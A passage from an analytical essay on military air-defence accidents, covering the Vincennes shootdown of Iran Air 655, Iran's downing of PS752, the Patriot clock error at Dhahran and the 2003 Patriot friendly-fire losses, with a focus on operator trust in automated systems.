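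| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 feet | An operator sees a military transponder code and announces an F-14 |
| 10:21 | 28 | about 7,000 feet | The ship tells the task force commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 10:22 | 20 | about 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers decides to hold fire |
| just after 10:23:45 | 15 to 12 | 11,000 to 12,000 feet | A petty officer begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
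| 10:24:05 | 11 to 12 | about 12,400 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:43 | 8 | 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

Standing orders required crews to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the first label was not evidence that Iran Air 655 was hostile. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, later ordered that guidance corrected.

### A code from another aircraft

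IFF transponders reply in several modes. Mode II is military, while civil and military aircraft both use Mode III. Flight 655 sent a Mode III code, 6760, from take-off until the missile hit, and the ship's computer recorded no other code for it. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment.

The officer announced an F-14 because a separate indicator had picked up a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The indicator accepted replies only from a chosen range of distances. An operator had set it on the airliner at take-off, but the setting didn't move with the aircraft and stayed near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The weather that day was carrying radio signals unusually far along the surface of the sea, so a reply from a military aircraft parked on the airfield could have reached the ship and appeared to come from the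 airliner. Fogarty offers this as a possibility, since nobody could trace the signal, but it fits the facts well.

The tactical information coordinator, the petty officer who kept the other stations informed of the air picture, then sensibly interrogated the aircraft again. He got only a Mode III response. An F-14 can also send Mode III, but one that had just answered in Mode II would probably have done so again, so the result should have weakened the identification considerably. The crew still put an F-14 tag on the large screen.

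### A climb that became a descent

The same petty officer was the main source of the altitude error. Once the aircraft was about 15 miles away, he used every gap on the internal voice circuit to report its range and altitude, and by the end he was shouting. He said it was descending and accelerating. His console would have shown it climbing at a steady speed of about 380 knots.

Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his endorsement of the report that they may not have reached this view independently, because all of them could have heard the petty officer on the same circuit. Memory added to the confusion. One supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was the falling airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit.

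Another possible cause is the change in the aircraft's track number. The *Vincennes* first labeled it 4474. The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, had reported the same aircraft as 4131 over the ships' shared data link, and the *Vincennes*'s computer matched the two tracks and adopted 4131. About three minutes later, a British warship used 4474 for a friendly aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. Anyone on the *Vincennes* who then looked up 4474 would have seen the altitude and speed of that aircraft, which was more than 100 miles away.

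Fogarty concluded that no mix-up of tracks occurred, because the data link never attached the number 4131 to two aircraft at once. That rules out a mix-up by the computers, but one operator did call up the old number, 4474, for five seconds. The operator would have seen a speed of 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that another crew member later gave for the airliner. But the airliner was then more than 20 miles away, and 4474 left the system 40 seconds later, probably before the false reports of a descent began. The operator's mistake may have contributed to the wrong speed, but it is a poor explanation for the wrong altitude.

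### Scenario fulfilment

Fogarty asked a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the testimony differed so much from the tapes. They attributed the difference to *scenario fulfilment*, in which people unconsciously distort new information to fit what they already believe is happening. On this view, the military code persuaded the petty officer that he was watching an F-14. He expected an F-14 that ignored warnings and kept coming to be diving to attack, so he perceived a dive.

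His second interrogation of the aircraft supports this account, because he had evidence against the F-14 identification and carried on as before. The timing fits less well, because by Fogarty's reckoning the altitudes that reached the captain were correct until 10:23:45, more than three minutes after the F-14 announcement. If a fixed belief was distorting what people saw, it should have begun to do so earlier, though perhaps the distortion needed the extra stress of the last minute. Fogarty also suggests simpler explanations. The petty officer may have read out only the range, which was falling, and listeners may have mistaken it for the altitude, or he may have confused the two figures on his display. Either mistake could happen to someone with no prior belief about the aircraft. The psychological account is plausible, but Fogarty says only that such distortion "may have played a major role".

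It also cannot explain why nobody caught the error. Rogers's principal adviser on air threats had the altitude on a console in front of him. He passed on the report of a descent without checking it, and told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The *Los Angeles Times*, in *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, named him as Commander Lustig. Crist censured him, but Crowe recommended against the censure and the defense secretary withdrew it.

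### What the display made hard to see

Four large screens gave Captain Rogers and his senior officers their main view of the battle. They showed each track's position, course and speed on a flat map, but they could not show altitude in real time, which appeared only as a number on the smaller readout at each console. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an officer had to look down, read the number, remember it and read it again a few seconds later. Rogers routinely left those readouts to people better trained to use them.

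Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the large screens. Crowe wanted them to show "ascending" or "descending" as well, and called for more work on the displays to help with rapid decisions. *Machine Failing* (2024) treats the *Vincennes* shootdown as one of four military accidents caused partly by flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software.

The case for blaming the design is strongest for the IFF indicator. It could show one aircraft's reply while the operator had selected another, which made it easy to attribute the reply to the wrong aircraft. Fogarty judged that Aegis had performed excellently and "functioned as designed", which was true of the radar and the recorded tracks, but he also asked the navy to look into making the indicator's setting follow the selected track. The altitude display was awkward, but a glance at it would still have been enough to make Rogers's adviser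 doubt that the aircraft was diving.

### The view from USS Sides

The *Sides* followed the airliner on its own radar and interrogated its transponder. Several of the ship's crew saw the Mode III code and saw that the aircraft was climbing, and two recalled judging that it was an airliner. The officer in charge of the ship's weapons did not remember hearing this. Another witness described growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft in the last minute before the *Vincennes* fired.

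The captain of the *Sides* judged the aircraft no threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. He gave these reasons: its course would not bring it close to his ship, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, it was sending out no radar signals, and past flights had been harmless. His reasons show he had not ruled out an F-14. He was also in an easier position than Rogers, because the aircraft was not flying towards him and he was not in a gunfight.

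His ship nevertheless had independent evidence about the altitude. The *Vincennes* had taken tactical command of the *Sides* about three minutes before firing, so Rogers's staff could have radioed it to ask for track 4131's altitude. The answer would have been about 11,000 feet and rising. The *Sides* could also have volunteered this, but its last contribution was to radio a warning to the airliner.

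### What Aegis did and did not identify

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, use the case to show how distrust of automation can cause harm. They write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. The Fogarty report contradicts them. Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing steadily at about 380 knots, on a nearly constant course inside a civil air corridor, with a transponder code that both civilian and military aircraft could send, but it did not identify the aircraft as civilian. Crowe wrote in his endorsement that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". People chose both of the track's labels, first "unknown, assumed enemy" and then "F-14".

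A weaker version of the claim holds up. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if the computer's data had been his only source. But this is a poor example of algorithm aversion as psychologists measure it, because Rogers and his adviser hadn't read the system's advice and so never rejected it.

Crowe at first repeated the crew's errors to reporters. He said that the aircraft had been diving, at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its normal corridor, according to the *Los Angeles Times*' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The tapes showed that all three claims were wrong.

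### Whether Rogers was right to fire

Fogarty and Crowe both found that Rogers acted reasonably given what he had been told. He first heard of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before his decision, and he had already let it pass 20 miles, the range at which he had said he would fire. His missiles would become less effective once the aircraft was within 10 miles.

Several of Rogers's other reasons for shooting were weaker than they looked. The aircraft had not answered repeated warnings, but according to the task force's own briefing, neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would reply on the military distress frequency, so silence there was almost no evidence of a threat. Silence on the civil distress frequency was slightly stronger evidence, although Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy with the climb and two air traffic control centres to be listening. Rogers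 had held fire at 20 miles partly because the aircraft was giving out no detectable radar signals, yet this later appears among his reasons for shooting, on the grounds that an F-14 can attack with its radar off. An airliner's weather radar would also have been hard to detect.

The crew also had a timetable that listed Flight 655 for 9:50 on Sundays, and 3 July was a Sunday. The operator who checked it found no departure at 10:17. A late flight was still a reasonable guess, and one officer stood up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

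His superiors disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it probably did not settle the issue, because even a climbing aircraft at that distance could have turned to attack.

Some invented figures can illustrate the dispute. Suppose that before hearing about the altitude, Rogers thought there was a 50% chance that the aircraft was an attacker. That estimate is not absurd, since fighter patrols as well as airliners had been taking off from Bandar Abbas and a battle was under way. If 60% of attackers would be descending at that distance, but only 2% of airliners that had just taken off, a report of a descent would raise the probability of an attack to 97%, and almost any captain would then fire.

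Suppose the adviser had read the console and seen that the aircraft was climbing. If only 10% of attackers would still be climbing, compared with 95% of airliners, the probability of an attack falls to about 10%, and firing makes sense only if a missed attack would be more than nine times as bad as shooting down an airliner. If Crowe is right that half of all attackers might still be climbing, the probability falls only to 34%, and a missed attack would need to be only about twice as bad. The correct altitude might therefore not have changed the decision of a captain whose main fear was for his ship. But it would have given him a real choice, and Fogarty himself called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile.

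Crowe told a news conference that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" that the aircraft was not joining the battle. Requiring clear evidence that an aircraft is harmless before holding fire sets the same low firing threshold that navy crews use to defend a carrier. Crowe also argued that an attacker could fly in a civil corridor and send a civil code. If any sign that an aircraft is civilian can be faked, an airliner can do little to show what it is.

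### A missile unit facing the wrong way

Thirty-two years later, Iran's air defences were waiting for an attack. The United States had killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani on 3 January 2020, and Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq in the early hours of 8 January. Iran expected retaliation, so at about 4:00 a.m. it raised its alert level and required the military to approve each civil departure, according to *World of Aviation*. The military approved Flight 752 at 6:10, and the Boeing 737 took off for Kyiv two minutes later.

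A Tor-M1, a tracked vehicle that carries its own radar and short-range missiles, stood west of the city. Iran's Civil Aviation Organization says the crew had moved it during the night and failed to reset its direction to north. The resulting error was 107 degrees according to the factual report of July 2020, and 105 degrees according to the final report of March 2021. This mistake "initiated a hazard chain", according to the earlier report as quoted by the German broadcaster DW.

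A radar with this fault measures distance and height correctly but rotates everything on the display by the same angle. The airliner was flying away from Imam Khomeini airport, which lay to the southeast. The defence publisher Janes (2020) reports that the crew believed it was approaching from roughly the southwest, and gives a figure of 52 degrees. That fits if 52 degrees was the aircraft's apparent course, since an aircraft flying northeast comes from the southwest. Subtracting the 107-degree error gives a course of 305 degrees, or northwest, the direction expected of an aircraft leaving the airport.

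According to Iran, the crew tried to report the target to the air defence coordination centre within 30 seconds of detecting it, but the message never arrived. The rules required the operator to get approval before firing, but he fired two missiles without it. Iran denied responsibility for several days, then admitted that the unit had mistaken the airliner for an American missile, according to WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020).

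### How much rests on Iran's word

Nobody disputes that the unit's missiles brought down the airliner, or that Iran's military had approved its departure. Canada lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents. According to *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (Fox and Van Themsche, 2021), Canada's transportation safety board appointed an expert to the investigation and accepted an invitation to the crash site. But the wreckage there couldn't show what the missile operator had seen on a screen several miles away.

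The following points come from Iran alone:

- the size of the alignment error, and the claim that the crew caused it by moving the vehicle at 4:54
- the claim that the unit was on standby until 6:07, five minutes before take-off
- the attempt to reach the coordination centre, and its failure
- the absence of any approval to fire

All four tend to blame one crew rather than its commanders, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make them false. A Canadian government team examined them in *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*. The team considered a misalignment likely but could not confirm how it happened. It was much more doubtful that the operator had been on his own, because a unit of this kind would normally work as part of a larger air defence network, and a 105-degree error should have been obvious to the command one level above.

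### The traffic that should have given it away

Four airliners left the same airport between 4:54 and the departure of Flight 752. The Canadian team points out that each would have seemed to come from the southwest on a display with this error. The unit would very likely have discussed some of these flights with its command to tell them from threats. Anyone who compared the reported directions with the list of departures would have found that the directions were all wrong by the same angle.

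Iran claims the unit was on standby, with its radar off until 6:07. If so, the crew could not have watched the earlier flights to make this check. The Canadian team doubts the claim because it would expect a unit on high alert to switch on its radar as soon as it was in place.

Even on Iran's account, the military could also have checked the track against Flight 752 itself, because it knew that an airliner was about to leave the airport. If the track in the southwest had been a missile, the radar should within a few minutes have shown both the missile and an airliner climbing out of the southeast, but it showed only one object. The track's distance from the radar would also have matched the airport's, since the fault did not affect distance.

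Suppose the crew had thought there was a 1% chance that their direction was wrong after the move, and that an unrelated target would appear at the right moment and distance by coincidence once in 200 times. One such match would raise the chance of a direction error to about 67%, and a second would make an error almost certain.

The crew could do this only if they knew about the departure. *Command and Control Failures*, another part of the Canadian analysis, notes that the coordination centre had civil radar data and the flight's details, but that Iran has never shown whether any of this reached the missile unit. If it didn't, the operator lacked the fact he most needed, and much of the blame belongs to whoever left him without it. He still knew that his call had not gone through, so he had no reason to think that anyone had checked his target.

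### Why neither trust nor distrust is enough

A crew that always believed the system would have spared Flight 655 but still shot down Flight 752. Always distrusting it might have saved Flight 752, but the *Vincennes* crew would then have relied even more on the shouted reports.

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, treat both shoot-downs as failures of human control over air defence systems. They argue that such control means little unless operators understand how the system works and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, and can question the system's output. The Iranian operator seems to have lacked all three. The last condition fits the *Vincennes* less well, because its crew needed to use the system's output to question one another. But their trouble with the IFF indicator is a clear case of operators not knowing a weakness in their equipment.

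The two systems' fault records also differed. Aegis had run almost without a break since the ship reached the Gulf, and weekly tests had found no significant decline in its radar. A crew member who heard that the aircraft was diving while the console showed a climb had good reason to believe the console. The Tor-M1 had been in its new position for little more than an hour, and a direction reference is more likely to be wrong just after a move. The system's earlier performance did not show whether the crew had set the reference correctly that morning.

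Rechecking the screen would have helped only the Americans, because their error arose after the radar data reached the console. The Iranian operator needed information from outside the vehicle, such as a list of departures or a bearing from another radar with its own north reference.

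## Patriot missile batteries in 1991 and 2003

The American Patriot air defence system has made both errors an operator fears. In 1991 a Patriot battery did not engage an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The second shootdown came after units had taken a precaution against another wrong launch.

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station where the crew sits, and several launchers. A battalion headquarters usually coordinates about six batteries. Patriot's designers meant it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft, and the US Army later adapted it to shoot down short-range ballistic missiles, which fall on their targets at several times the speed of sound.

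### A clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Alpha Battery, which protected the air base there, did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

Patriot's radar first searches the whole sky. When it finds something that might be a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should appear next and processes only the radar echoes from a small zone around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the computer confirms it as a Scud and tracks it.

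The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time. The computer counted tenths of a second since it was switched on, then converted the count into seconds using only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so each conversion came out slightly low. The error was less than one millionth of the elapsed time, but it grew with every hour the computer ran.

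| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After a battery had run for about 20 hours, its range gate, the area where the radar searched for an incoming missile, had shifted so far that a Scud would fall outside it. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so its radar searched for the Scud in the wrong place.

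The fault produced no report for the crew to question, so a battery with a displaced range gate looked much like one with no Scud to shoot at.

The battalion commander was watching the Scud on a monitor in his bunker and could see that Alpha Battery was not tracking it, according to *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), an Associated Press story in The Seattle Times based on Army documents. The missile was then about 20 miles from the air base, a distance a Scud covers in about 20 seconds.

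### "Very long run times"

The Army had learned of the problem two weeks earlier. Patriot's designers had expected a battery to move every few hours, but in the Gulf the batteries stayed in place. American commanders chose not to attach data recorders because they feared a recorder might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, and on 11 February the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours.

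The shift grew in proportion to running time and would reach 50%, the point at which Patriot lost its target, after 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials never used the data to calculate this limit. They thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other users did not run their systems for eight hours or more.

They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Seattle Times reports instead that the tape carrying the software arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, but that nobody installed it in Alpha Battery's computer until after the attack. Both dates could be right if the tape took two days to cross the country. The newspaper also reports that the technicians sent no alert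 to operators, which is hard to reconcile with the message of 21 February.

Crews could have avoided the error without the new software by switching the computer off and on, which reset the clock and took 60 to 90 seconds. A battery that restarted every eight hours would have been offline for about 0.3% of the time, and its range gate would never have shifted by more than 20%. Alpha Battery ran for 100 hours without a restart and was probably unable to track a Scud for the last 80, so even a slight suspicion of the fault would have justified restarting.

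The crew had little reason to suspect the system. A warning about "very long" running times left them to guess whether it applied, whereas an instruction to restart every eight hours would have required no judgement. The project office had the eight-hour figure but did not pass it on. It later said it had given the change no significance because "no prior related tracking problems had been seen". American units were unlikely to see any because they had left their recorders off.

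### Automatic and semi-automatic modes

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led a study of the 2003 shootdowns. His paper *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot cannot fire until an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

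An engineer at the manufacturer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that operated briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept missiles at the edge of space at the start of a nuclear war. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, where tracks are easier to misidentify. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the automatic mode was too brittle for use against aircraft, and when the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode.

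Patriot crews switched to automatic mode in 1991 because Scud ballistic missiles arrived too quickly for an operator to handle each step of the engagement. The Army credited Patriot with shooting down nearly every Scud, which outside scientists disputed, and came to trust the automatic mode more than Hawley (2007) thought wise. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* quotes the attitude that followed: "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

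According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

### One minute to identify a Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down the British Tornado ZG710, killing its pilot and navigator. The aircraft was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun its descent to Ali Al Salem air base.

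The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. Their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight towards them. They sent an IFF interrogation, got no reply and fired one missile in self-defence. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, which identified several contributory causes.

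Patriot's computer used criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending to land met those criteria. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The battery also had no data link to battalion headquarters because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they could not see the wider air picture, which might have shown a friendly aircraft going home. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, the other Tornado in the pair had working IFF. If the crew had known that the silent track was flying with a friendly aircraft, they would have had good reason to doubt that it was a missile.

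Coalition aircraft used two IFF codes in Iraq, an unencrypted one called Mode 1 and an encrypted one called Mode 4. The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, perhaps because of its poor communications, so it could check only Mode 4, and the Tornado did not answer. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any interrogation during the mission.

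McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, argues that Mode 1 would have served as a double-check, but that depends on what had failed. If only the encrypted mode had failed, a Mode 1 reply could have saved the aircraft. If the whole transponder had lost power, as the board suspected, the aircraft would not have replied in Mode 1 either, and the Patriot crew might have taken this as confirmation that it was hostile. The missing data link was probably the more serious gap, because information from headquarters did not depend on the Tornado's transponder.

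The board estimated that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley gives less than ten seconds, and The Cove gives three minutes from the first classification to the Tornado's destruction. The three minutes would include the missile's flight, so this fits the board's estimate. Ten seconds is harder to explain, unless it covers only the last stage of the decision. The board's estimate is the best of the three because it had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. McCarthy thinks the crew probably could not have got an answer from headquarters over the radio relay even in a minute.

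The board found that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. An anti-radiation missile keeps heading towards the radar, while a landing aircraft levels off or turns, so a few more seconds of tracking would have been a check on the classification. The board did not say how many seconds the crew would have needed. Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and the Army had trained the crew to engage early but not to recognise false alarms.

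### Counting a missing reply twice

Patriot's criteria for a hostile missile included the lack of an IFF reply, and the board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the computer's classification. The crew believed that the classification and the lack of a reply were two pieces of evidence, but when they interrogated the track and got no reply, they mostly learned what the computer had already taken into account.

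Invented figures can illustrate the size of this mistake. Suppose that about one track in 4,000 is a missile, and that the system flags 99% of missiles and one in 1,000 friendly aircraft. A flagged track then has about a 20% chance of being a missile. If the crew treat the missing reply as fresh evidence, ten times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft, they would put the chance at about 71%.

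If there is a 20% chance that the target is a missile, the crew should fire only if missing a missile would be more than four times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. At 71%, they should fire even if shooting down a friendly aircraft would be twice as bad as missing a missile. Counting the same silence twice can therefore make a doubtful shot seem justified.

According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigation found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed. The crew could hardly have known how broad the computer's criteria were, and they had no quick way to check. Their commanders knew the battery had no data link and still let it fire based on the computer's classification. McCarthy recommends that the Army reconsider whether to allow this when friendly aircraft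 greatly outnumber threats.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado loss, commanders ordered Patriot units to put their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode and keep tracking, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley believes commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch.

Pilots were also growing suspicious of Patriot. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery's radar. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* says that the battery had mistakenly tracked the fighter, which attacked in response. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, says that the battery was mistaken for an enemy missile site. A pilot who detects a radar tracking the aircraft has to decide whose radar it is, much as a Patriot crew has to decide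 whose aircraft it is tracking. Knowing that the radar was American no longer reassured pilots much. The air power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*, writes that allied aircrews felt more stress whenever they flew within Patriot's range.

On 2 April, Navy Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*. Near Karbala, in central Iraq, Patriot reported a ballistic missile. By Hawley's account, there was no missile, and investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars or other equipment. The tactical director, who controlled the batteries from battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready."

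The director meant only to prepare for a launch. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that uses its own seeker to find and hit the target. It searched for a ballistic missile but found and hit White's aircraft, killing him.

The official summary from US Central Command, which ran the war, gives a different account. As reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), it says that two batteries and the battalion's command centre each mistook a real aircraft, the F/A-18, for a missile. It says that each other's reports made them "increasingly confident", and that the command centre intentionally ordered the launch of two missiles.

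Hawley studied the incident for the Army and had access to its investigations, but part of his account is his own inference. In 2007 he too wrote that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18, and he did not describe a false missile track until 2017. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents. It therefore remains unclear from the sources whether the computer generated a false target or misclassified a real one, and whether the tactical director meant to fire.

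### Why suspicion was not enough

If Hawley is right about the order, the precaution helped cause the launch. Putting a launcher on ready had been a preparatory step, but with the launchers on standby and the batteries in automatic mode, it triggered the launch. The tactical director either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot it under pressure. It would have been safer to keep the order to prepare separate from the order to fire.

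The precaution also gave the crews a chance to check the track again, but no new information. The second battery's agreement was not independent evidence. If both batteries were tracking the F/A-18, they were applying the same classification rules to the same aircraft. If the track came from interference, the same interference may have affected both radars. To check the track usefully, the crews needed information from another kind of sensor or from whoever was controlling the friendly aircraft.

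The second loss was hard to predict from the first. A Tornado with a dead transponder had met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Ten days later, crews saw what appeared to be a ballistic missile, the threat Patriot was there to stop and the one they had most reason to believe it could recognise. Someone who fully understood the Tornado case might have narrowed the criteria for anti-radiation missiles and still trusted a ballistic missile track.

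Joseph Cirincione, who directed a congressional assessment of Patriot after the 1991 war, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that commanders should have withdrawn the system until they knew why it was shooting down aircraft. That would have saved White. But the investigations took many months, and Iraq was firing missiles that might have carried chemical warheads. Withdrawing every battery would have given up a lot of protection because of one unexplained error, though commanders could have withdrawn those without a data link.

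### Warnings before the war

Hawley reports several near misses during the 1991 war in which Patriot, in automatic mode, misidentified friendly aircraft. These reports were anecdotal, but later operational tests showed that the system sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and Hawley found that crews' training and procedures never covered it.

The failings of IFF were even better known. The Defense Science Board reported that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it already had in many training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had tried hard to fix the problem. Given this record, crews had much less reason to treat a missing reply as evidence of an enemy.

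Hawley had also written a paper in 1992 warning the Army about its reliance on automatic operation. After the 2003 losses he gave the unpublished paper to the officer leading the Army's inquiry, and one of the investigators told him that it had "predicted everything that happened". Hawley, Mares and Giammanco published a version in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005). That version mentions the 2003 losses, so readers cannot tell from it exactly what the original predicted.

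Hawley (1994), *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, is a better test because it was published before the war. Hawley warned that operators who only monitor a computer lose track of the situation and let their skills decay, and may then react too slowly when something abnormal happens. This warning describes the 2003 crews quite well, but it also describes many other accidents with automation, and it does not mention aircraft that look like missiles. Hawley says that his field is good at predicting the kinds of error that will occur but very weak at predicting when or how often.

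The human factors specialists also shared some of the blame. Hawley reviewed 20 years of the Army's assessments of how soldiers used Patriot and found that the test results had shown signs of trouble, but his community "did not raise a red flag". Assessors had often attributed the errors to training and left them to be fixed later, and in most cases nobody fixed them.

The Army as an institution therefore had good reason to doubt Patriot's classifications before the war, but most of the crews did not, because nobody had told them about the test results.

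### Two out of eleven

American Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the invasion. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. The Army general in charge of air defence considered that unacceptable and asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate.

The figure measures how often the targets that Patriot units fired at were friendly, not how likely Patriot is to misclassify a friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition sorties and about 60 Patriot units, and estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many possible observations, even an extremely rare error could produce two shootdowns.

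However, the count of 11 engagements excludes missiles that Patriot never fired at. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, quoted in *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003), pointed out that the Army had documented 23 Iraqi missile launches and nine intercepts. The Defense Science Board replies in effect that only nine missiles threatened areas Patriot was defending, and that it engaged them all. But the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* notes that the Army did not fully explain why the system failed to target several of the others.

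| What is counted | Result | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Targets that US Patriot units fired at | 2 of 11 were friendly (18%) | Wrong classifications on which nobody fired |
| Coalition sorties | 2 of 41,000 ended in a Patriot shootdown (1 in 20,500) | How many of the flights came within Patriot's range |
| Iraqi missile launches | 9 of 23 intercepted (39%) | Whether each missile threatened a defended area |

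The cases in which crews did not fire could matter a good deal. According to CBS-11 News (2004), Robert Riggs, a reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery during the war, found evidence that friendly aircraft had shown up on Patriot radars as incoming threats. If crews recognised many such errors and held fire, Patriot's classifications were less reliable than two mistakes in 11 engagements suggest, and the crews were better at catching errors.

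The sample is also very small. Even if the 11 engagements were independent and alike, a 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 2% to 52%. They were not alike, because nine of the ten targets engaged as ballistic missiles were correctly identified, while the only one engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. An officer who saw the anti-radiation missile symbol in April 2003 therefore had more reason for doubt than the overall error rate of 18% implied, although one case is very little evidence.

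The error rate also would not carry over to another war, because it depends on how many enemy targets there are to shoot at as well as on how good the system is. If Iraq had fired ten times as many missiles at defended areas, and Patriot had hit them all and made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been about 2%. If Iraq had fired none, the same two mistakes would have made it 100%.

### When there is no time to check

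Hawley does not conclude that people should approve every shot. In a *saturation attack*, an enemy fires so many missiles at once that the defence cannot deal with them all. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and an officer needs ten seconds to check each one, the officer can check only six. Hawley warns that operators who trust the automation too little may keep it from doing the one job it clearly does better than they do.

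A saturation attack also makes the system's reports more credible. A track classified as a ballistic missile is much more likely to be real when many missiles are in the air than on a night with little missile fire and many returning bombers. Operators therefore have less need to check each track, as well as less time. Even so, a large number of tracks does not prove that an attack is real, since a software test put a false mass attack on NORAD's screens in 1979.

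The Defense Science Board estimated that over 30 days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly flights outnumbered the ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged by about 4,000 to 1. It judged that the system's mostly automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for these conditions. The Board still called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Data from other sensors supported eight of the nine intercepts, the ninth probably succeeded, and none of the nine missiles did any damage.

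That success makes the reaction to White's death harder to judge. The US Air Force, which had authority over Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission, so Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot "out of the fight".

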